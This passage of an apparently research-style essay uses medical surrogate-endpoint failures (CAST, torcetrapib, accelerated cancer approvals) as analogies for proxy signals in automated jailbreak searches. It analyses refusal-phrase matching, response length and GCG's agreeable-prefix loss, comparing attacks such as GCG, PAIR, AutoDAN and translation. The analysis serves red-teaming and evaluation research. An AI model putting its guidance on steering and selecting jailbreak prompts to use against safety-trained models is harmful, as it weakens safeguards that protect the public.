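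2. Doctors then gave each patient the trial drugs openly, looking for one that worked. A drug had to cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%.
3. Patients who responded went into the randomised part of the trial and received either an active drug or a placebo, without knowing which.

By March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the second step, and 1,727 of them had responded and gone on to the third. The investigators randomised only people whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so drugs too weak to change the surrogate could not explain a bad result.

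The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. In that time, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, included a few more patients and raised the totals to 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

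| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The third drug in the trial, moricizine, did not look dangerous at first. The investigators kept testing it in a second trial, CAST-II, but stopped that trial early too because of excess deaths.

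#### Why the drugs killed, and why nobody had noticed

The investigators could not explain the deaths at the time. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that now seems most likely. Flecainide slows the electrical signal spreading through the heart muscle. Where part of the muscle is short of blood, a slowed signal can loop back and set off the kind of rhythm the drug was supposed to prevent. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions. This may be why 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, even though non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups. Counting extra beats could not have revealed either effect.

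Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that earlier drug-company data on more than 3,000 patients gave no sign of the danger. They also noticed that deaths from abnormal rhythms were unusually rare in the CAST placebo group, about as rare as among heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no extra beats. The selection of patients probably contributed. Across CAST and CAST-II, the 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of death or cardiac arrest from an abnormal rhythm than the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. Much of that difference remained after adjustment for age, medical history and heart function. Responding to the drug was a sign of a healthier heart, so a doctor who compared responders with non-responders could easily have concluded that the drug was saving lives.

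Before CAST, researchers knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats and that extra beats predicted death, which are the first and third of Prentice's conditions. They had not tested full capture, the requirement that the drugs affect survival only through the surrogate. They also lacked a set of randomised trials showing that drugs that suppressed more beats prevented more deaths. Either test would have required counting deaths in patients randomly assigned to these drugs or a placebo, as CAST later did.

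Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors applied this result too broadly, since nearly four-fifths of the patients had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack and many probably still had heart muscle short of blood. They cite a study of patients with stable coronary disease and a different rhythm disorder, in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of those on another class of drug. Doctors chose each patient's drug, so the patients given flecainide may have been healthier to begin with. Even so, a surrogate's success or failure in one kind of patient may not carry over to another.

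### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with low levels of it have more heart disease. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Pfizer tested it in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, and some also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

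Pfizer stopped the trial when an interim analysis found 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, as MDedge reported. In the full results, the drug raised the rate of major cardiovascular events by 25% and the death rate by 58%. Daniel Rader, the senior author of the first published paper on torcetrapib, told the JCI that there had been legitimate doubts about whether the drug would help much, but he hadn't expected it to do harm.

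Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gives two possible explanations for the harm torcetrapib did. The drug may have had a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, since it raised blood pressure by an average of 5.4 points after a year. Or blocking CETP may itself be harmful, perhaps because the extra HDL doesn't work normally. Anacetrapib, a later drug that also blocks CETP, doubled HDL and lowered major coronary events by 9% in REVEAL, a trial of more than 30,000 people, so blocking CETP isn't harmful in itself. But the accompanying fall in LDL would predict roughly the same 9% reduction, so doubling HDL seems to have added little. Torcetrapib probably failed both because it had a harmful side effect and because raising HDL, the surrogate, did little to prevent heart disease. Buzby's *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients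 with uncontrolled LDL* (2025) reports that cardiologists now discuss CETP blockers mainly as a way to lower LDL.

### Cancer drugs and accelerated approval

In many less dramatic failures, a treatment improves the surrogate but hardly changes the outcome. A well-known example is bevacizumab (Avastin), which restricts a tumour's blood supply. In E2100, a trial of 722 women with advanced breast cancer, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy doubled the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 2008 because of the delay in tumour growth. Later trials found shorter delays and still no clear gain in survival, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

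The FDA had used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Of the 83 cancer approvals of all types that the FDA granted between 2009 and 2014, 55 used at least one surrogate, according to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association*.

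In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs granted between 2013 and 2017, each of which had had at least five years for confirmation. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

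The surrogate may not have misled in the other 26 cases. Deaths are rarer than changes in a surrogate, so a trial can easily miss a real effect on them. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a 2026 study, simulated cancer screening trials and found that they detected an effect on advanced cancer 76% of the time but an effect on cancer deaths only 37% of the time. Many trials would therefore seem to discredit a valid surrogate. A missed effect can't explain the results for CAST or torcetrapib, where the outcome clearly got worse.

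Comparing many trials gives a better test of a surrogate. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across them, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57. For time to tumour growth, it was 0.42. Squared, these are only about 0.32 and 0.18, and the confidence intervals were wide. Doctors often assume that shrinkage is a valid surrogate because patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but checkpoint inhibitors may also affect a tumour long after a trial has recorded whether it shrank.

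### Surrogates that held up

LDL cholesterol is among the best-supported surrogates in medicine. Regulators approved early statins because they lowered it, and proof that one of them, simvastatin, prevented heart disease came about five years later. Three kinds of evidence now support using LDL as a surrogate.

Many large trials have tested very different ways of lowering LDL. In 2016, Silverman, Ference and colleagues combined 49 trials with 312,175 participants. For each fall of 1 mmol/L in LDL, statins reduced major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by 23%. Diet, two other kinds of drug and an operation on the gut, which all help the liver to clear LDL from the blood, together reduced these events by 25% for the same fall in LDL. It is unlikely that such different treatments all have side effects that produce the same relationship between LDL and vascular events.

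Biologists also understand how LDL causes heart attacks. LDL particles build up in the artery wall, and the deposits can eventually block the blood supply to the heart. People who inherit very high LDL tend to have heart attacks young, even if they have no other risk factors.

A surrogate validated for only a narrow range of treatments can still save a lot of time. Buyse and colleagues accepted disease-free survival as a surrogate in one form of breast cancer, with support from eight trials of a single type of drug. In those trials, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Using the surrogate could therefore halve the length of a trial, as long as the new treatment resembles those already tested.

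Even LDL isn't a reliable surrogate for every drug. Torcetrapib lowered it by 25%, which should have reduced heart attacks if the relationship found with statins had held. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate may not carry over even to another drug in the same class, especially if that drug has unintended effects of its own.

Good evidence of a causal path isn't enough without trials either. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle whose level in the blood depends mostly on a person's genes. Genetic studies had long suggested that it causes heart disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). In November 2026, researchers reported the first large trial of a drug aimed at it, pelacarsen, in 8,323 people with heart disease and high levels of the particle. The drug cut those levels by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's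 *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and related events. CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) describes essentially no difference when the researchers broke the results down by other illnesses and by type of event. One possible explanation is that high levels do cause heart disease over a lifetime, which is what the genetic studies measured, but that lowering them after the damage is done doesn't help.

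### Three failure patterns

These cases suggest three things to look for in any proxy, including the signals that guide automated red-teaming searches.

A treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, as their makers promised, but killed patients through their other effects on the heart. In red-teaming, a tester should be most suspicious of attacks that change the whole character of a response, and should read some of the responses as well as scoring them.

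A surrogate can also predict an outcome without being part of what causes it. HDL cholesterol levels predict heart disease, but doubling HDL seems to have done little to prevent it. A tester can check for this problem by changing the proxy in a way that has no other obvious connection with the outcome, and seeing whether the outcome changes too. If the proxy is response length, for example, the tester could ask the target model for longer answers to the same requests and have a judge compare how harmful they are with the originals. If the longer answers are no more harmful, rewarding length will waste much of the search.

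Finally, a surrogate may have been validated on a different class of treatment. LDL was a good guide to the effects of statins but a bad guide to those of torcetrapib, and evidence on tumour shrinkage under chemotherapy did not show whether it was a useful measure for checkpoint inhibitors. A red-teamer faces the same problem when a search moves beyond the attacks used for validation. Judging more examples of those attacks would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to the new ones. The evidence for LDL became convincing because diet, drugs and surgery all gave nearly the same result, so a tester with a fixed budget for judging would do better to spread it over attacks that work in different ways.

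## Refusal phrases and output length

Models tend to decline requests in stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't assist". In refusal matching, a program searches each response for phrases from a fixed list and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Refusals are also usually short, so a program can treat a longer response as a sign of progress. Neither signal measures whether the response is harmful.

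### How refusal matching works

A widely used list of refusal phrases comes from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. Wan and colleagues print a version with 37 phrases. Most are typical of refusals, but the list also includes "never", "cannot", "is not" and "Hello!". Complete instructions for a crime would count as a refusal if they included a warning such as "never skip a step". Any response that contains none of the phrases counts as a success, even if it is an unusually worded refusal or a harmless answer to a different question.

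Matching refusal phrases became common because it costs nothing, takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same text. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gives these reasons for using a 30-phrase list as its main measure on about 215,000 responses, with a language-model judge as a second measure. It acknowledges that the list produces both false positives and false negatives.

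Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 14 used refusal matching, 39 used classifiers and 35 used language models as judges, and many combined several methods. Newer work still uses refusal matching as one part of a larger score. The search in *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate up to 120 points, 20 of which depend only on the absence of refusal phrases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lists text patterns for detecting direct refusals alongside the instructions for its judge.

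### Agreement with a human reader

In the comparison of evaluators by Wan and colleagues described earlier, the annotator read the 1,040 GCG responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B without seeing any automated verdicts, and labelled 48 as successes. Refusal matching identified 41 of the 48 and wrongly counted 27 others as successes, so its precision was about 60% (41/68) and its recall was about 85% (41/48).

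| Evaluator | Successes found, of 48 | False successes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 41 | 27 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | 45 | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, scoring from 0 to 10 with stated criteria | 41 | 24 | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, answering yes or no with stated criteria | 39 | 8 | 83% | 81% |

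Refusal matching did nearly as well as one of the GPT-4o judges, which found the same number of successes and made three fewer false alarms. A tester could have used refusal matching as a filter and sent only the 68 responses without a listed phrase to a better judge. This would have avoided 93% of the judging but missed 7 of the 48 successes.

Refusal matching is much less suitable for deciding when to stop a search. It wrongly counted 27 of the 992 harmless responses (2.7%) as harmful. If such errors were independent, a search that stopped at the first response without a listed refusal phrase would have a 75% chance of a false alarm within 50 harmless responses.

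All these figures depend on the labels of one annotator, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling the 1,040 responses. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, steps towards the goal counted as harmful even if they would not work. For milder ones, such as fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm. Another annotator might judge some responses differently. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 48 successes. The 95% intervals run from about 48% to 71% for precision and 73% to 93% for recall.

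Under GCG, refusal matching counted more successes than the yes-or-no GPT-4o judge on both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The reverse was true for a second attack, which edits the model's internal computation to suppress refusals. Refusal matching put its success rate at 76.5% on Llama 2 and 83.1% on Llama 3, while the judge put it at 86.5% and 91.3%. Nobody labelled the second set of responses by hand, but a likely reason for the reversal is that long, compliant answers often contain ordinary words such as "never" and "is not", which refusal matching treats as signs of refusal.

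### What changes during an attack

The best evidence for using non-refusal as a signal comes from *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). Beyer and colleagues ran five attack methods on 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, two of which had extra protection against attacks. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack, sampled many responses to each prompt, and scored the responses with StrongREJECT. Their results show how the range of responses changes as an attack proceeds, whereas most studies judge only the response to the final prompt.

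The scores fell into roughly three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. As GCG ran against Llama 3.1 8B, the share of refusals fell, but the share of non-refusals that were harmful barely changed. This held for cut-offs for "harmful" from 0.3 to 0.7. GCG showed the same pattern on two of the other three models. On the third, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to resume refusing after it starts to comply, the share of non-refusals that were harmful did change.

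This pattern is close to the full-capture condition. If refusals are never harmful, the harm rate is the non-refusal rate multiplied by q, the share of non-refusals that are harmful. Unlike the attack in the 1,000-prompt example, GCG left q almost unchanged on three of the four models, so the harm rate rose roughly in proportion to the non-refusal rate.

The same relationship limits the signal. If q stays at 0.4, the harm rate can't rise above 40%, however long the search runs. A search can increase non-refusals, which are necessary for harmful answers, but once every response is a non-refusal, all prompts have the same score. The program then can't distinguish a prompt that produces vague generalities from one that produces working instructions.

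A richer signal might not help as much as this suggests. One of the five methods, REINFORCE-GCG, feeds a judge's scores back into the search, so Beyer and colleagues expected it to make compliant answers more harmful. It mostly reduced refusals, just as GCG did. They got similar results with StrongREJECT as the judge inside the search, and could not explain why. With these ways of editing prompts, the choice of signal may matter less than the kinds of edits the search can make.

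The study has some limits as evidence for refusal matching. It identified refusals by StrongREJECT score, so a phrase list would add its own errors. Some of the attacks, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, had no meaningful effect on the share of non-refusals or on how harmful they were, so they provide little evidence about the link between refusals and harm. The judge also scored too many responses as harmful. Two people checked 400 responses that it had scored as harmful, and they agreed with it in only 59% of the cases from ordinary single-response runs and 54% of those from runs in which just one of many samples had passed. If the judge's error rate shifted during the attack, the measured q could therefore stay constant while the true value changed.

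### Differences between attacks

A program can choose between kinds of attack only if q is similar for all of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* has the figures to check this. It applied eight attacks to 50 requests on each of three models, and scored the results with both refusal matching and a Qwen3 judge following StrongREJECT's criteria. The last column roughly estimates q by dividing the number of successes under the judge by the number under refusal matching.

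| Attack | Successes by refusal matching, of 150 | Successes by the judge, of 150 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 | 4 | 0.03 |
| PAIR | 137 | 31 | 0.23 |
| Repeated rewording | 132 | 34 | 0.26 |
| GCG | 99 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Nested fiction | 99 | 56 | 0.57 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves a set of prompts | 95 | 55 | 0.58 |
| Persuasive wording | 93 | 79 | 0.85 |
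| Harmful examples placed in the prompt | 21 | 23 | 1.10 |

The ratio ranges from 0.03 to above 1. It can exceed 1 because the judge sometimes accepted a response that contained a listed phrase. A program that chose its attack by refusal matching would pick translation, which the judge ranked last.

These results also allow an estimate of the trial-level association. Subtracting each model's score on plain requests from its score under each attack gives 24 pairs of effects, one on the signal and one on judged success. Their squared correlation is about 0.02, similar to the 0.03 for complete response in breast cancer. Leaving out translation raises it only to about 0.11. The estimate is crude because the attacks had different numbers of tries and nobody had checked this judge against human judgments. Even so, it suggests that a rise in non-refusals under a new kind of attack is very weak evidence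 that harm has risen too.

Translation did so badly because the target models often misunderstood the task. In 31 of 50 responses, one model, Vicuna, translated the harmful request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it. *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, guards against a related problem. It rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change such as translation, because the response tells the user nothing new.

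Repetition also produces harmless non-refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 100 times without any attack. All 50 requests eventually succeeded according to refusal matching, compared with 25 according to the Qwen3 judge. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that matching refusal phrases correlated poorly with human judgements, and that attacks commonly failed because the responses were unhelpful. It attributes this to the irrelevant material that attacks add to the prompt. The wording that gets an attack past refusal also directly damages the answer, which makes refusal matching an unreliable surrogate.

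A defender can deliberately make the absence of refusal phrases an unreliable sign of a successful attack. *Snare* (2026) introduces a defence against searches that optimise a prompt and tests it against AutoDAN, which counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrases. The paper reports that every non-refusal AutoDAN produced against two of the three defended models was harmless, as were 96% of those against the third. AutoDAN still counted these harmless responses as successes.

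Changes in ordinary safety training could have a milder version of the same effect. *GPT-Red* trains the target model to respond to attacks by either refusing or giving a safe answer, whichever suits the request. A model trained this way may answer a dangerous question with general safety advice and no apology, which refusal matching would count as a successful attack. *GPT-Red* avoids this problem by rewarding the attacker according to how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer.

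### A signal with only two values

Refusal matching can also fail to guide a search that hasn't yet found a non-refusal. A strongly protected model may refuse nearly every early prompt, and every refusal scores zero. If one prompt in 1,000 avoids a refusal, the search has to try about 1,000 prompts on average before one scores above zero.

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) make this criticism and test it in *RL-JACK*. Their program uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward) to choose among ten ways of rewriting a prompt. The reward measures how closely the target model's response resembles an answer to the same question from a model without safety training. They compared the program with a version whose reward was 1 for a response without refusal phrases and 0 otherwise.

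| Reward used in training | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference answer | 90% | 63% |
| Refusal matching | 70% | 40% |

The percentages are success rates by refusal matching, so the program trained on refusal matching did worse even on the measure it was trained to raise. Its two-valued signal gave it no information about which failed prompts were closer to working, whereas a signal with many values gave some. This is a different problem from a search raising its score without raising harm.

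Chen and colleagues also object that refusal matching doesn't test whether a response is relevant. In their example, a user asks how to build an app that encourages dangerous driving, and the model explains how to build one that promotes healthy living. They also found that refusal matching can miss successes, because Llama 2 7B sometimes began to answer a harmful question and then added a refusal. On the 50 questions they considered hardest, refusal matching gave their method a success rate of 28%, while GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the responses relevant. A relevant response need not be harmful, so the gap overstates the number of missed successes. But a search that discards every response with a late refusal will lose some promising prompts.

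### Response length and word counts

Length takes many values, so it could provide the gradual feedback that refusal matching lacks. A model that declines usually needs only a sentence or two, because it has no information to convey. A model that complies has to give steps, explanations or a finished text. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *PathSeeker*, noticed while attacking models by hand that the vocabulary of the responses grew as the models moved from refusing to answering. They built a reward on this observation. After each attempt, their program does the following:

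1. It asks a language model to pick out the parts of the response that could help to answer the question.
2. It counts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in those parts.
3. It compares the total with the previous one and turns the change, Δ, into a reward.
4. It averages this with a second reward, calculated in the same way from a judge's harm score.

The reward for a change in the count is

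$$r = \begin{cases} \log(1+|\Delta|) & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ -\log(1+|\Delta|) & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

This measure tracks length, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a measure of how rich the vocabulary is. The program adds up the words in each part of the response and counts a word again each time it appears, so repeating one relevant sentence ten times makes the total ten times as high. Counting each distinct word once would fix this, but a long digression would still earn a reward.

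The logarithm creates another weakness, because one large change counts for less than the same change spread over several steps. Ten steps that each add 10 words add a total of about 24 to the reward (using natural logarithms), while a single step that removes all 100 words subtracts only about 4.6. A program could therefore accumulate reward without lasting progress by repeatedly lengthening responses gradually and then shortening them all at once. Lin and colleagues do not report that this happened. A reward proportional to the change itself would prevent it.

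They also tested what each half of the reward contributes. The table gives success rates on 100 questions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, first for the best prompt template the search found and then for the best five, where a question counts as a success if any of the five works. The last row comes from a separate experiment.

| What guided the search | Llama 2 7B: best one, best five | GLM-4-air: best one, best five |
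|---|---|---|
| Word count only | 70%, 92% | 89%, 99% |
| Judge's score only | 74%, 95% | 88%, 99% |
| Both | 98%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| Nothing (random changes) | 74%, 91% | Not tested |

On Llama 2, word count alone did no better than random changes. The judge's score alone did hardly any better, so the result doesn't show that word count is an especially poor signal. Combining the two did much better than using either alone, which suggests that length may be useful as an addition to a harm score. The combined search may also have had a lucky run, since Lin and colleagues warn that random variation in several parts of their system affects the results. Their word count saves little compute compared with the judge, because it requires a language model to read every response, and the judge is a language model that takes similar compute to run.

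Direct tests of length as a search signal are rare. The closest is in *PathSeeker*, which tests a count of relevant words instead of plain length. *ECHO* (2026) tests a related scorer that counts how many of the request's words appear in the response, and it was only slightly better than random scores. The rest of the evidence concerns whether longer responses tend to be more harmful, which is an individual-level association.

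Among refusals, length is only weakly associated with harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examined 998 refusals of between 6 and 95 words and found a correlation of 0.21 between length and harm score, so length accounted for about 4% of the variation in harm. Of these refusals, 96.3% had the safest possible score. One training method produced much longer refusals than training on a fixed refusal sentence, but the average harm score was the same after rounding. A search that rewarded length would favour these longer explanations of why the model won't help.

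When attacks succeed, length and harm can be more closely related. *HauntAttack* (2025) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. Under several of the paper's own attacks, the stronger models often wrote longer responses that scored as riskier. Under some older attacks, the stronger models generally gave safer responses, which were sometimes shorter. The paper attributes both patterns to whether the model recognises the harmful intent. It says models stop or change the subject when they recognise it, and otherwise work through the request in detail. In this account, length and harm have a common cause, so lengthening a response by other means would not make it more harmful.

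A search is likely to find those other means. Suppose length and harm are normally distributed across candidates, with a correlation of 0.21. The longest of 100 responses will then be about 2.5 standard deviations longer than average, but only about 0.5 standard deviations more harmful. Most of the extra length comes from something other than harm. Sampling more responses increases both figures, but length grows about five times as fast. Even this assumes that the correlation holds for unusually long responses, where padding may be most common.

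Chatbot training shows this problem. Developers often train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. People tend to prefer fuller answers, so the reward model learns to favour length and the chatbot learns to write more, whether or not the extra text is useful. This effect, called length bias, appeared even though length was only one influence on the score. A red-teaming search that optimised length directly would favour padding more strongly. The comparison is imperfect because most of those chatbots were answering harmless questions, while a target model under attack can also refuse.

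A long response can be harmless. It may be a safe answer, such as a page of general advice. It may also comply but answer the wrong question. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model agreed to a bomb-making request and then gave a recipe for sauce. Other responses repeat themselves until they reach the maximum length, so they all get the same length score.

Hedged partial answers are harder to score. A response may give two useful steps, warn the reader at length and then decline to continue. Refusal matching usually rejects it because of the closing words, while scoring by length counts the warnings as well as the steps. Neither signal isolates the two steps, the only part relevant to harm. A search needs to recognise such responses because a prompt that produces a partial answer may need only small changes to produce a complete one.

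A weak signal can still be useful if it has a small enough role in the search. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) guides its search mainly with two harm judges, but adds a minor term for whether the target model engages with the request. This term has a weight of 0.3, compared with 2.0 for the HarmBench classifier's confidence. It is meant to give the search some direction when a whole group of candidates has nearly equal harm scores. Response length could serve the same purpose early in a search, when most responses are one-line refusals and a longer one is at least a change. Its weight should fall once the judge's scores begin to differ, because a longer response may still contain nothing harmful.

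## The likelihood of an agreeable opening

A program that can read the target model's output probabilities can measure how likely the model is to begin its response with a set phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. This signal is finer than refusal matching because it can distinguish between prompts that the model refuses. If the agreeable opening had a one-in-a-million chance after one refused prompt and a one-in-a-thousand chance after another, the search can keep the second prompt and build on it.

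### How the program calculates it

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt x and an opening made of the tokens y₁, …, y_k, the program multiplies the probabilities of the k tokens and takes the negative logarithm of the result, which researchers call the loss:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

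A loss of zero means the model is certain to begin with exactly this phrase. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for the prompt with the lowest loss. Many later methods do the same.

Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and a target written for one request is useless for the next. They also decided against targeting only the first token, because a prompt could make "Sure" very likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Their target phrase therefore repeats the request.

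This signal takes little compute because the program doesn't have to generate a response. It attaches the opening to the prompt and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all k tokens. The loss also has a gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the program replaced any token of the prompt. GCG uses the gradient to find promising replacements, calculates the exact loss for a batch of them and keeps the best. Refusal matching can't guide the search this way because it works on finished text.

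### The assumption about the rest of the response

Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model in a "state" where agreement is its most likely response will probably go on to supply the harmful content. Let o be the probability of the opening, h₁ the chance that a response with this opening is harmful, and h₀ the chance that any other response is. The overall chance of harm is then

$$H = o\,h_1 + (1-o)\,h_0$$

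The loss measures only o. Lowering the loss is sure to raise harm only if h₁ is greater than h₀ and the changes to the prompt don't change either one. This is the full-capture condition, with the opening as the surrogate.

Part of this assumption is that the opening affects the rest of the response. Anyone who runs an open model can test this by writing the first words of the response and letting the model continue. Because the prompt stays the same, any difference in harm must come from the opening. *Blink of an eye* (2025) reports such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, with a StrongREJECT classifier as the judge. The chance of a harmful response jumped once the researchers had forced only a few tokens of an agreeable phrase.

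### Enriching a pool and picking a winner

A search that uses the loss at every step usually also uses it to select the final prompt. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, tested the two uses separately. They ran GCG on 30 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,000 steps per request and 256 candidates per step. The lowest-loss candidate succeeded on 20% of the requests. When they instead tried every candidate from the search and counted a request as solved if any worked, the figure rose to 77%.

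Much of that difference arises because the first figure is based on one candidate per request and the second on about 192,000. A perfect method of choosing from this pool would score 77%, so that figure is best read as a ceiling.

Comparing the lowest-loss candidate with a random one is fairer. On requests where at least one candidate worked, an average of 12,321 did, or about 6% of the pool. A random pick would therefore have succeeded about 5% of the time across all 30 requests, so choosing by loss succeeded roughly four times as often. In Liao and Sun's plot of the candidates for one request, lower-loss candidates were also more likely to work, but some of them failed and many with higher losses worked.

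These numbers are small, and a harder test gave a less favourable result. It used 100 requests, 56 of which Liao and Sun chose because no candidate had worked on them before. The lowest-loss candidate succeeded on one request, though 16 had at least one successful candidate in the pool. Picking a candidate at random would have worked about as well as picking the one with the lowest loss.

The loss thus seems able to enrich a pool, meaning that candidates with better scores succeed more often than the others. To pick the winner, a signal must rank a working candidate first whenever there is one, and on the first 30 requests the loss failed to do this in about 17 of 23 cases. A tester can still use an enriching signal to make a shortlist. In another experiment, Liao and Sun searched for a single string to add to any request and saved the lowest-loss candidate from each step. The candidate with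 the lowest loss overall succeeded on 23% of the same 30 requests, while trying all of the roughly 257 saved candidates solved 83%. At the price given earlier for a low-cost judge, checking 257 responses costs about one cent per request.

The judge's false alarms matter more with so many tries. Liao and Sun counted a response as harmful only if both a phrase list and a trained classifier flagged it. On seven of the 30 requests, none of the roughly 192,000 candidates passed both checks, so false alarms on ordinary refusals must be very rare. We can infer little from this about false alarms on harmless responses that don't refuse.

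Some of the trouble with choosing comes from averaging. When a program wants one string that works on many requests, it usually minimises the average loss over all of them. A request that already succeeds still has a loss above zero, so the program can keep lowering the average on easy requests while the hard ones stay unsolved. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used the loss on the hardest requests and the share of requests below a set loss, at two points in the search. Adding these measures only to the final choice, with everything else unchanged, raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 55% to 79%. The same change raised the rates of two later GCG variants from 52% to 67% and from 77% to 83%. All of these measures are calculated from the likelihood of the opening, so the better choice required no judging during the search.

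### How a low loss can hide a refusal

Liao and Sun examined low-loss candidates that had failed and found that the first token of the opening was often still unlikely, even though the model ranked nearly all the later ones at or near the top. This can happen because the loss formula scores each token as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones. After "Sure, here is how", the next few words are easy to predict from the request, whatever else the prompt contains. In a real run, though, the model has to produce "Sure" first, and if it produces "Sorry" instead, the high probabilities of the later tokens no longer apply.

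Suppose that two prompts give these probabilities for an opening of ten tokens:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Total loss | 4.00 | 5.11 |
| Average loss per token | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Chance of the exact opening | 1.8% | 0.6% |

GCG would keep prompt A because its loss is lower. But A leads to an agreeable first word only 2% of the time, compared with 60% for B. With B, the model usually starts to agree and then drifts from the exact wording. If the model always writes its most likely token, as it did in Liao and Sun's tests, B produces the whole opening word for word, while A produces a refusal if "Sorry" is the most likely first token. The loss correctly ranks the two prompts by the chance of one exact phrase, but a tester cares about agreement in any wording.

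Liao and Sun tried giving more weight to the first few tokens, but this did not get rid of these failures.

### Agreement without harm

Even when the model produces the opening, the rest of the response may be harmless. In one example from *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024), a model answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice. The researchers ran GCG on 50 requests and four models and labelled 800 responses by hand, counting a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but often stopped after the opening phrase or drifted into something harmless.

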